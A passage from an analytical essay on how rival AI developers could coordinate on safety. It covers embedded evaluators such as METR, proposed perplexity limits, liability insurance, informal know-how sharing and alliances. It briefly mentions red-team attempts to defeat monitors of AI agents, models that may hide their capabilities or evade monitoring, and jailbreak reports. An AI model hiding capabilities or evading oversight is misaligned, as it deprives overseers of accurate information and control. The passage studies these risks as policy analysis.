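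The two companies needed little from a contract to carry out this exercise. Neither had to reveal an unreleased model, and anyone with an account could have run similar tests, though with more safeguards active. Because both companies published at the same time, neither could embarrass the other without risking the same treatment. A contract to test models before release, and to delay those that fail, would place a much greater burden on each company and give it more to hide.

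Testing in pairs also becomes unwieldy as the number of companies grows. OpenAI found its part of the exercise fairly straightforward but wanted more standard testing tools before any further round. Six developers form fifteen pairs, and each would have to learn to test five rivals' models. One outside evaluator could cover the same companies with six contracts.

### Hiring an outside evaluator

METR, a nonprofit, evaluates frontier models for several competing developers. In February 2026, it began examining the risk that AI agents might cause harm inside the companies that build them. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models. Each company received a private report and could then approve which non-public evidence METR published, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier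 Risk Report*.

Rivals that use the same evaluator can end up with similar practices without negotiating with each other. The evaluator METR, for example, lists three-week attempts to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic (published in March 2026) and OpenAI (published in October). But each company could decide what METR saw, so the tests were comparable only as far as both companies allowed.

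An ordinary auditor depends on its client's fees. METR avoids this by taking no payment from the companies it assesses, though it accepts free use of their models. It raised funding commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, so an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six employees workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, but kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

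This arrangement led to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which appeared in November and examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had data on each stage of training, internal benchmark scores and the company's forecasts for a future model. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews.

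METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a multiple as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable safety argument, but a company trying to protect its lead could give the same reason, and outsiders cannot tell how much each motive contributed. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Such a right would be useful in any evaluator's contract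 because it lets readers know how much they are taking on trust.

Halfway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, and the evaluator had no power to insist on it. That division is the central choice in the University of Chicago model, and rivals who had agreed to be careful would badly want to know it.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had predicted such trouble in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Gyges replied that bank supervisors work for the state, whereas Anthropic can send METR away. Gyges also argued that free use of AI models is worth a lot of money and that METR's 35 or so employees cannot monitor a company of thousands. Some of those employees, Gyges added, have close social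 ties to people at AI companies, as METR acknowledges.

METR has published findings that a captive evaluator would probably have withheld. In a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. However, METR still depends on developers for access, and it warned that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. This is the hold-up problem, with access at stake instead of money. A fixed contract of several years would reduce the problem, especially if a developer that ended the contract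 early had to publish its reasons.

The dispute over Anthropic's August report shows how much can depend on an evaluator's judgement. The public version described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below 2 and it thought a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. If a contract had required Anthropic to pause at 2, the company could have cited these data to justify continuing, and its rivals could have cited the same data to accuse it of cheating.

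### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a more mechanical standard. Developers would adopt common limits on a measure called perplexity and cross each one only once they could monitor AI behaviour well enough. Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability and backed perplexity as a way to measure progress.

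Perplexity is a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers train a language model to predict the next fragment of a document, a stage called pretraining. They can then run it on new text and record the probability it gave to each fragment that actually came next. Suppose it gave one fragment a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the average probability (a geometric mean). Perplexity is the inverse of this average, here 4. A model would get the same score if it always split its probability evenly among four fragments, one of which was correct. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

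Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss. The loss of OpenAI's models fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when they began to solve open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1, and the average probability of the correct fragment rose from 37 to 47 percent. Small differences in loss can therefore accompany large differences in ability, so the parties would have to define the limit and the measurement precisely.

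A limit based on a single number is attractive for a contract. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure but prefers it to a limit on computing power, because developers keep learning to get more from the same computers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those terms, a court would have nothing to enforce. Even an agreement that included them might face an antitrust challenge.

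Anthropic's chief science officer replied in December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and praised loss as a research tool, but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. The main one is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining, in the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, when developers reward it for good results on tasks such as writing code. The Chinese news report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) gives Kaplan's comparisons, which use Anthropic's internal index of overall capability.

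| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3's | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5's | 149 |

A limit on loss would have treated GPT-4o and o1 the same. It would also have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable.

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could, with almost no effort, change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. On most AI benchmarks, companies are tempted to make their models look better instead. Loss is hard to fake in that direction if the test text was not in the training data, but it is easy to make worse. A measure that works well for research can therefore fail as a limit, because the limit gives companies a reason to score badly.

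The third objection is that a limit would shift effort toward work it doesn't cover. If a contract restricted only pretraining, companies would put more into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. The contract could therefore make AI more dangerous even if every party fully complied.

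Some of this can be fixed. Each company currently measures loss on its own private code, so a loss of 0.80 at one company can't be compared with 0.80 at another. A neutral evaluator could make the figures comparable by running every model on the same secret text. Kaplan would also track the ability of finished models, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. Using several measures makes each one harder to game, but it brings back the disputes that a single number was supposed to avoid. A finished model may hide what it can do, and METR and Anthropic had just disagreed about the size of the speed-up from AI.

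### What customers and courts make developers pay for

People outside the industry who can hurt a developer financially can also pressure it to be careful. Customers do this when a failure harms them. A law firm whose AI system invents court cases will look for a better one, so rival developers will all work on accuracy without having to agree to it. But a customer loses nothing when a stranger uses the same model to plan an attack. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that market forces discipline developers much less for accidents that strike other people than for harm to a product's buyers, particularly when those accidents are catastrophes.

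Liability law covers some of this gap by making a company compensate the people it harms, whether or not they were customers. Insurance turns the risk of paying that compensation into a yearly premium. Before setting the premium, an insurer investigates the developer and decides whether to cover it and on what terms, which is called underwriting. If a developer has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $500 million in damage, the expected loss is $5 million a year, and the premium must be at least that much. If a safeguard would halve the risk, the insurer can take $2.5 million off the premium, which gives the developer a reason to adopt the safeguard if it costs less than that. An insurer that offers the same discount to every developer will spread the safeguard across the industry.

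One danger of insurance is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once somebody else bears the loss. Insurers counter it by making customers pay part of every claim, monitoring their conduct and refusing to cover companies that ignore certain standards. They may also do safety research and share the results. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, says insurance reduces harm only when these efforts outweigh the moral hazard it creates. Critics cite insurers that priced risk too low to win business, or that encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

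If the law requires developers to carry insurance, an insurer has a power that METR lacked at Anthropic. A developer that refuses to show the insurer its records may lose its cover and therefore its right to operate.

### Losses larger than a firm can pay

A company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could cause more damage than it can pay for. Suppose a developer with $10 billion in assets has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer expects to pay only $100 million, because bankruptcy wipes out the rest. A precaution that costs $300 million and halves the risk would reduce the expected harm to the public by $500 million but save the developer only $50 million, so the developer will not take it.

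Voluntary insurance does not solve this problem. Full cover would cost the company at least $1 billion a year and protect it from a loss it values at $100 million. If it bought only $10 billion of cover, the precaution would save the insurer no more than it would have saved the company. Halving a 1 percent risk saves half a percent of the insured sum, so the cover must be at least $60 billion for the saving to reach $300 million. No company in this position would buy that much unless the law required it.

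Trout argues that such distortions make it possible for insurance to improve safety. Other distortions include competition for market share, overconfidence among founders and the damage that one company's accident does to every company's reputation. Whether insurance does improve safety depends on the type of risk, customer and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. Trout thinks that the conditions for frontier AI are promising but that a suitable market is unlikely to form by itself.

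Trout prefers a single specialised insurer for a few major developers, covering catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. A lone insurer would not have to underprice risk to keep its customers. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its policyholders. Members would pay for one another's accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected, much as nuclear operators do. Trout wants legislators to require this cover and to bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because they leave the risk with that company. Trout also favours liability rules that don't require victims to prove carelessness, or that make a single party responsible for an accident.

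A mutual brings back some moral hazard among its members. If five members share all claims equally, a member that adds $100 million to its own expected claims bears only $20 million of the increase. The mutual therefore has to charge riskier members more, which requires members to judge their rivals' precautions in detail and persuade them to accept the judgement. A licensed private certifier could judge the precautions instead, though it would need the same access to developers' secrets.

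Pricing is harder still because there has been no AI catastrophe on which to base a premium, whereas car insurers have data from millions of accidents. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $100 billion loss at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in 50, the fair yearly premium is $100 million by the first estimate and $2 billion by the second. Pooling the companies' money does not settle which estimate is right. The pool is also limited, since five developers with $10 billion each could raise at most $50 billion. Once the damage exceeds what the mutual and its backers can pay, the mutual is judgment-proof too and has no financial incentive to keep the disaster from getting worse.

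## How far can informal networks spread safety practices?

Much of the useful advice one AI developer could give another is too minor, or too hard to specify in advance, to be worth a contract. For example, an engineer who cannot stop a model from revealing a customer's data may need only ten minutes with someone at another company who has solved the same problem. Whether they talk depends on whether they know and trust each other. Powell's networks consist of continuing relationships like this one, in which people help each other without being ordered or paid to.

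Reciprocity gives the second engineer a reason to help, since the first may be able to return the favour. Reputation extends this to strangers, because a mutual acquaintance can vouch for the caller. People also take practices with them when they change jobs. Amanda Askell, a co-author of OpenAI's 2019 paper on safety cooperation, later joined Anthropic. Professional norms also apply across companies. Security researchers, whoever employs them, generally warn a product's maker about a fault before they publicise it, and those who don't lose standing among their peers. A developer can also publish what it knows. Publication reaches people with no contacts in the industry, but it also helps competitors that give nothing back and, if it reveals a safety flaw, attackers.

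### Know-how trading between steel mills

Steel makers exchanged technical secrets by telephone in the 1980s. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) studied American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap. He interviewed managers at the four largest firms, six others chosen at random, and Quanex, which other firms had described as unusual. All except Quanex routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct rivals. Some trained a competitor's workers free of charge or sent staff to help it set up unfamiliar equipment. Von Hippel could not check these accounts independently, but the managers described very similar behaviour in detail.

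When asked for help, an engineer considered how vital the information was to the company and whether the caller was likely to be useful later. Nobody kept accounts, but managers expected a fair return. Chaparral, one of the largest firms, let competitors into its plant only if they let Chaparral into theirs. Engineers sometimes misjudged what they were giving away. One firm earned an extra $140 a ton because only it could roll a particular shape of steel. It lost that premium when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated its sales department.

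Von Hippel explains when companies gain from trading know-how by splitting the value of a piece of know-how into two parts. *R* is what it is worth to a company when a rival also has it, and Δ*R* is the extra value of keeping it from that rival. If two companies each have one piece that the other lacks and both share, each ends up with two pieces, each worth *R*, for a total of 2*R*. If neither shares, each has *R* + Δ*R*. Sharing is therefore better for both when *R* is greater than Δ*R*, that is, when the know-how a company receives is worth more than the exclusivity it gives up.

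Even then, a company would do best in a single exchange by taking the other's know-how and offering nothing, which leaves it with 2*R* + Δ*R* and its partner with only *R*. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation again depends on the prospect of further exchanges. If a company that withholds once never gets help again, it gains Δ*R* now and loses *R* − Δ*R* in every later exchange. If each exchange counts for a fraction *d* of the one before, the later losses add up to (*R* − Δ*R*) × *d*/(1 − *d*). These losses exceed the immediate gain when *dR* is greater than Δ*R*, meaning that the value of the return favour, discounted for delay and for the chance that it never comes, is greater than the competitive advantage given up.

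### A jailbreak report and a training method

Suppose two AI developers can exchange either reports of new jailbreaks or methods for training more capable models. The amounts below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| | Jailbreak report | Training method |
|---|---|---|
| Value when both companies have it (*R*) | 2.0 | 20 |
| Extra value of keeping it secret (Δ*R*) | 0.2 | 60 |
| Each company's total if both share | 4.0 | 40 |
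| Each company's total if neither shares | 2.2 | 80 |
| Total for a company that takes and gives nothing | 4.2 | 100 |
| Total for a company that gives and gets nothing | 2.0 | 20 |

The companies should trade jailbreak reports as long as they value the next exchange at more than a tenth of the current one. They should not trade training methods, because each would be $40 million worse off even if both shared as agreed.

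A company may also gain by warning a rival that will never return the favour. If a scandal at the rival would cost the company $0.5 million in lost public confidence, the value of keeping the jailbreak secret falls from $0.2 million to −$0.3 million. The company should then send the report, unless the embarrassment of sending it cancels the benefit. Von Hippel gives the example of chemical companies telling rivals about the hazards of dioxin.

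Some safety research has commercial value, which puts it on the other side of the table from jailbreaks. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and Google's DeepMind jointly published a way to train AI using human judgements of its behaviour. They were working on safety, but the method later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. A company that discovered something similar today would have a strong commercial reason to keep it secret.

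Secrecy can also be more valuable at some times than at others. Aerospace engineers told von Hippel that they exchanged most know-how freely until a competition for an important government contract approached. They then stopped, because a rival no longer had time to develop the same know-how itself, and they started again after the award. AI developers compete through product launches, and another launch is always coming, so their engineers may never reach a point when they can resume sharing freely.

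### Close ties among New York dressmakers

In New York's clothing industry, manufacturers send work out to contractors' shops. For *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations*, the sociologist Uzzi (1996) interviewed 43 people at 23 clothing firms. The interviewees distinguished one-off deals, in which only price mattered, from "special" relationships, in which they trusted their partners, told them more and worked with them to fix problems.

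One manufacturer that was moving all its production to Asia gave its close contractors nine months' warning and told the others nothing. This was risky because contractors who knew they were losing the account might have neglected the work. One contractor said he kept up the quality in return for the manufacturer's trust. In a simple repeated game, cooperation breaks down once the players know which round is the last. Personal loyalty can apparently sustain cooperation even then, which would be valuable in a race to AGI that may have a last round.

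New relationships usually began with an introduction from someone both sides trusted. One contractor charged a manufacturer he hardly knew 40 cents instead of 80 to cut a garment, because a mutual friend had asked him to help her. General reputation mattered less than Uzzi had expected, because firms came and went, rumours conflicted, and a bad manufacturer could cheat people for years before others found out.

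Uzzi then used trade union records on 484 contractors, 125 of which failed in 1991. To measure how close a contractor's ties were, he squared the share of its work that went to each manufacturer and added the results. A contractor that split its work 40, 50 and 10 percent among three manufacturers scored 0.16 + 0.25 + 0.01 = 0.42, and one that worked for a single manufacturer scored 1. For an otherwise average contractor, the predicted chance of failure was 27 percent with the most scattered ties and 14 percent with the closest.

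The benefit reversed when the manufacturers' own networks became too closed. Uzzi scored each manufacturer in the same way, by how it divided its work among contractors. For each contractor, he then averaged the scores of the manufacturers it served. His estimates imply that a contractor was least likely to fail when this average was about 0.26, roughly the score of a manufacturer that uses four contractors equally. Failure was more likely when the manufacturers spread their work very thinly or relied on a smaller circle. Uzzi's explanation is that firms in a closed circle stop hearing about new methods and may keep supporting one another out of obligation when they can't afford to.

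These figures cover a single year, and reliable contractors may simply attract loyal customers. They also describe buyers and suppliers rather than rivals, and a firm's survival rather than public safety. Still, the danger of a closed circle seems likely to apply to AI. If safety researchers at the main developers have all worked together and read the same papers, a good test will spread among them quickly, but they may all overlook the same danger.

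### Three ways to run a network

Once a network has more than a few members, somebody has to call meetings, keep the contact list up to date and deal with disagreements. In *Modes of Network Governance*, Provan and Kenis distinguish three ways to do this. In shared governance, the members run the network together. Under a lead organisation, one member makes the main decisions for the others. In the third form, a separate body does nothing but administer the network. This body may be a single coordinator or an office with staff and a board.

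| | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for specialist skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared governance | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Lead organisation | Scarce, and centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Separate body | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

Provan and Kenis derive these conditions from earlier research and do not test them. They suggest that shared governance works best with fewer than six to eight organisations, because the number of relationships grows much faster than the membership. To govern together, members need trust in most of those relationships. With a lead organisation, each member only needs to trust the leader. A separate body needs a level of trust between these two, since the members must cooperate well enough to supervise it.

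The leading AI developers are few enough for shared governance but don't meet its other conditions well. They agree that a catastrophe would be terrible but disagree about how likely one is and how much speed to sacrifice to avoid it. Provan and Kenis warn that organisations with similar purposes can find it especially hard to work together when they compete. A lead organisation could coordinate the developers with less agreement, but the others would have to let a competitor set the agenda and perhaps read their incident reports. Common tests and emergency responses also require coordination skills that perhaps none of the developers can spare. A separate body therefore seems best suited to these tasks, though informal contact may be enough for occasional warnings between engineers.

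### Copying a rival's safety policy

Developers have copied one another's practices without any such body. In a safety framework, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. Anthropic published one in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, 16 companies promised at a government summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and Meta released its framework in February 2025. Imitation may explain the first three, but governments helped spread the practice after that.

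The frameworks were similar in form, but each company chose its own thresholds and could revise them. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Companies that watch one another closely can copy weaker rules as well as better ones.

Access for outside evaluators spread faster, at least as a promise. In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving them continuing access similar to an employee's, whether or not its rivals did the same. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Sam Altman called this a "great idea" and said OpenAI would follow. This resembles the University of Chicago model, in which one company's credible commitment changes what its competitors do. Anthropic later gave METR's staff access, so its commitment had a practical effect.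 Altman's reply was only a statement of intent and did not require him to accept any particular terms of access.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier developers published a joint letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of controlling the pace of automated AI research. They wanted the option to slow down but did not call for an immediate slowdown. An early copy lists 1,171 signatories, and Willison (2026) reports 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and senior researchers at Google and Meta.

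The staff had some support from management. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording, according to Altman, who had also discussed the need for pacing with White House officials.

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In the two-firm assurance game, a developer would be careful only if it thought its rival was more than two-thirds likely to be careful. A private conversation might persuade one company that its rival is worried, but leave it unsure whether the rival knows that it is worried too. When senior people from both companies sign the same public statement,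 they reduce doubt about whether each company is worried and whether its rival knows.

However, signing the letter is easy, and a company that intends to race can still let its employees sign. The letter acknowledges that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. If the developers face a prisoner's dilemma, each could agree with the whole letter and still rush.

The letter changed what developers could say publicly about their rivals' concerns, but it didn't create an inspection system or a limit. Its request also depended on the government, and by September the president was dismissing fears of AI catastrophe as "a hoax", according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

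### Private talks between three rivals

On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace. They could respond so quickly because they had not yet agreed on what a slower pace meant. A binding commitment would have had to specify which training runs to delay, for how long, and how anyone would check.

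The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that the three companies began private talks about such a body before Amodei's essay. On 15 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, said that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who proposed in July that an industry-funded organisation test the most powerful models before release, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

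The talks led to a plan for a standards body, which the companies hoped to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. This is more substantial than a joint statement, though the plan does not yet oblige anyone to test or delay a model. Private contact probably suited this stage because each company could find out what the others might accept without first committing itself in public. But the companies were designing a formal organisation, presumably because they did not expect private contact to be enough for testing and auditing.

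### Insiders, outsiders and cheats

Employees can embarrass a company, but they cannot decide what it does. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen restrictions on the use of AI, after the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to loosen its own. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* notes that both employers were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected.

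Researchers who resign in protest give up more than those who sign a statement, so their protest is more convincing. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, shortly before the chief executives called for a slowdown. But researchers who leave lose access to the information that colleagues elsewhere would find most useful.

Members of a network usually punish a cheat by no longer helping it, which works only if they notice the cheating. A developer that keeps a jailbreak to itself looks the same as one that has found nothing, and Uzzi's dressmakers show how slowly a bad reputation can spread even when people are paying attention. Cutting a company off also puts everyone else at risk, since an uninformed developer is more likely to have an accident.

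Companies outside the network may suspect its members of colluding. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them. A small group can agree more easily, but it may choose practices that suit companies with large testing budgets and shut out everyone else.

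National borders further limit how far informal networks can spread safety practices. Von Hippel foresaw that American or Japanese chip makers might trade know-how at home while excluding foreigners. Martindale (2026), in *AI leaders clash over safety fears*, reports that Chinese authorities dismissed the September warnings as fearmongering. Supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were also much less enthusiastic about a slowdown. A bill before the US Congress would let American developers share information about cyber and biological threats and about attempts by Chinese companies to extract their data. Chinese developers are unlikely to join a network whose members use it partly to warn one another about them. Publishing safety tests avoids this problem because engineers in China can read them without knowing anyone in the network, but nobody can make their employers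 use them.

As commercial stakes rise, companies also become willing to share fewer kinds of information. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing for potentially record-breaking stock market listings in 2026, although OpenAI postponed its own. In the table above, trading a jailbreak report becomes unprofitable once keeping it secret is worth more than $2 million, however reliable the partner is. Von Hippel found that oil and chemical companies often sold or licensed their most valuable know-how instead of trading it informally. Quanex, the one steel firm that refused to trade, barred visitors from its plant and said it had nothing to learn from the other firms. An AI developer that believed it was far ahead could refuse to trade for the same reason.

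## What happens when competing firms form alliances?

An AI developer that thinks its know-how is too valuable to share informally may still trade it within an alliance, an agreement by independent firms to pool some resources for a particular purpose. Alliances range from licences and research contracts, which bind the partners least, to the equity joint venture, a new company that the partners own together. Each partner in a joint venture has money at stake and usually a seat on the board, so in Williamson's model it is the hybrid closest to a hierarchy. Companies have formed so many alliances since the 1980s that researchers can compare them in large numbers, which is not yet possible with AI safety agreements.

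### How much structure an alliance needs

Transaction cost theory concentrates on investments that lose value when a relationship ends. Oxley (2009), in *Appropriability hazards and governance in strategic alliances*, a reprint of a 1997 article, considers several other things that make contracts risky, including the danger that a partner will use the knowledge it sees elsewhere. Oxley found that firms choose more hierarchical alliances when this danger is greater. A contract can specify exactly how a buyer may use a licensed chemical formula, but it can't list everything a partner's engineers will learn during a year in the company's laboratory. Joint ownership gives the engineers' employer something to lose by misusing what they learn, although it doesn't stop them from learning it.

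Much of what makes a frontier developer competitive is knowledge of this kind, such as which training methods work and which waste money. Developers would therefore probably demand a heavy agreement before they let a rival's staff watch them train a model, and many would refuse altogether.

Partners may also need a common authority to organise the work, even if they trust each other completely. If two developers want to test how their AI agents behave on a shared network, for example, somebody has to choose the tasks, set the dates and decide what to do if one company updates its model halfway through and spoils the other's results. This need grows with how much the partners' tasks depend on each other, so it is much greater when companies respond to an attack together than when they swap threat reports.

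Alliances can also have too much structure. In research alliances between telecommunications firms, excessive bureaucracy reduced innovation more than inadequate protection against cheating did. This is a reason not to build a joint venture where a contract would do. But the number of innovations does not measure any harm to outsiders.

Companies that have worked together before may need fewer formal protections, because each has seen how the other behaves and wants to keep the relationship. If so, trust can replace shared ownership. Some researchers find that repeat partners write simpler agreements, but others find that they write more elaborate ones, perhaps because the partners have learned what they should have written down the first time. AI developers have little shared experience, since OpenAI and Anthropic first tested each other's models only in 2025. Small joint projects would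 be useful partly as practice for larger ones.

### Rivals as partners

Park and Russo (1996), in *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation*, studied why so many joint ventures in the electronics industry fail. They used event history analysis, which estimates how likely a venture is to end at each point, given that it has lasted until then. They found that ventures are significantly more likely to fail when the partners compete with each other outside the venture.

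A modest difference in yearly risk compounds over time. To take invented figures, suppose a venture between firms in separate markets has a 10 percent chance of failing each year, and competition between the partners would raise that to 20 percent. The venture's chance of lasting five years would fall from 59 percent to 33 percent. Frontier developers are in the riskier group, partners that compete, because they sell similar products to the same customers and recruit from the same small pool of researchers.

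The end of a joint venture doesn't always mean it failed, since two developers might write a good test together and end the venture because they have finished. But joint ventures end more often than completed projects can explain.

A more serious problem is that researchers can study only the ventures that companies formed. Suppose ten pairs of rivals consider a venture, and six decline because they rightly expect it to collapse. Of the four that go ahead, one fails. The recorded failure rate is 25 percent, but it would have been 70 percent if all ten pairs had tried. Studies of alliances therefore probably make cooperation between rivals look easier than it is. This matters if a government pushes reluctant AI developers into a joint body, because the data leave out rivals that chose not to cooperate.

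### Learning races

A firm may join an alliance mainly to learn what its partner knows, and leave when it has learned enough. *The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) explains this by distinguishing private benefits from common ones. A firm gets private benefits by using what it learns from its partner in its own business outside the alliance. Common benefits come from the joint work and go to all the partners. Competition within the alliance is most severe when a firm's private benefits are large compared with its common ones.

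Suppose companies A and B set up a joint laboratory to study how to monitor AI agents. Each spends $1 million a month on staff. While a company still has something to learn from its partner, it gains $2 million a month in private benefits. A will finish learning in six months, but B needs twelve.

If the common benefits are worth $1.5 million a month to each company, A stays after it has finished learning, because it still gains more than it spends, and B completes its twelve months of learning. But if the common benefits are worth only $0.5 million a month, A would lose $0.5 million a month by staying, so it leaves after six months. B then makes $9 million instead of the $18 million it would have made in a full year.

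If B foresees this, it can double its staff and learn everything in six months. It then makes $15 million, which is more than $9 million but less than the $18 million it could have made at its own pace. A may speed up in response, and each firm now has a reason to teach the other as little as possible. Khanna and his co-authors call this a learning race.

They relate the danger to "relative scope", meaning how much of a firm's whole business the alliance covers. A firm with many activities outside the alliance can use what it learns in many other places. A safety alliance would cover a small part of what Google or OpenAI does, so by this measure the temptation would be strong, though it would depend on the subject. A warning about an attacker has few uses beyond defence, but research on making models follow instructions has many other uses. For example, developers found that training from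 human judgements helped sell chatbots.

*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) comments that this theory's simple economic models leave it somewhat disconnected from how managers run alliances. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2021) built a model in which partners race in some cases but help each other in others. A firm may make its operations easier to understand so that its partner can learn from them. It may even reduce its own ability to absorb the partner's knowledge, because a partner with less to fear will share more.

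An AI developer could similarly staff a joint safety laboratory with people who agree not to work on its commercial models for a year after they leave it. The company would learn less from its rival, but the rival would have less reason to hide information. The promise is also fairly easy to check, since an employee's move to a product team is hard to keep secret for long.

### Do contracts drive out trust?

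People often assume that a detailed contract substitutes for trust, or even damages trust because the partner infers that it is expected to cheat. Others think that contracts and trust are complements, each making the other more valuable.

Suppose an exchange is worth 3 to the partners with neither a good contract nor trust, and 5 with either one alone. If it is worth 9 with both, a contract adds 4 with trust but only 2 without it, so contracts and trust are complements. If it is worth 6 with both, a contract adds only 1 with trust, so they are substitutes. If it is worth 4 with both, the contract has crowded out trust, and the partners would have done better without the contract.

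Poppo and Zenger (2002), in *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?*, used survey data on information services that companies buy from one another. They found that formal contracts and relational governance complement each other. Managers who wrote more customised contracts also relied more on trust and cooperation, and Poppo and Zenger attribute improvements in performance to the combination. They argue that a contract makes expectations clear, while trust helps the partners deal with what the contract leaves out.

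Managers may put more effort into both contracts and relationships when a deal is important, so the two could appear together even if neither helped the other. Evidence from outsourcing is also mixed. South Korean information technology executives reported that detailed service agreements went along with better relations. But in business process outsourcing, trust replaced contract terms about goals and expected activities.

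The disagreement may be partly about different kinds of clause. A clause specifying whom two AI developers should call about a stolen model, and what they should send, makes it easier for each to act well and to see that the other has. A fine for every late report may only make them more guarded. The companies in these surveys were buyers and suppliers, which both gain when the service improves. Rival developers have less reason to be generous when something happens that their contract doesn't cover.

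### How SEMATECH's members narrowed its agenda

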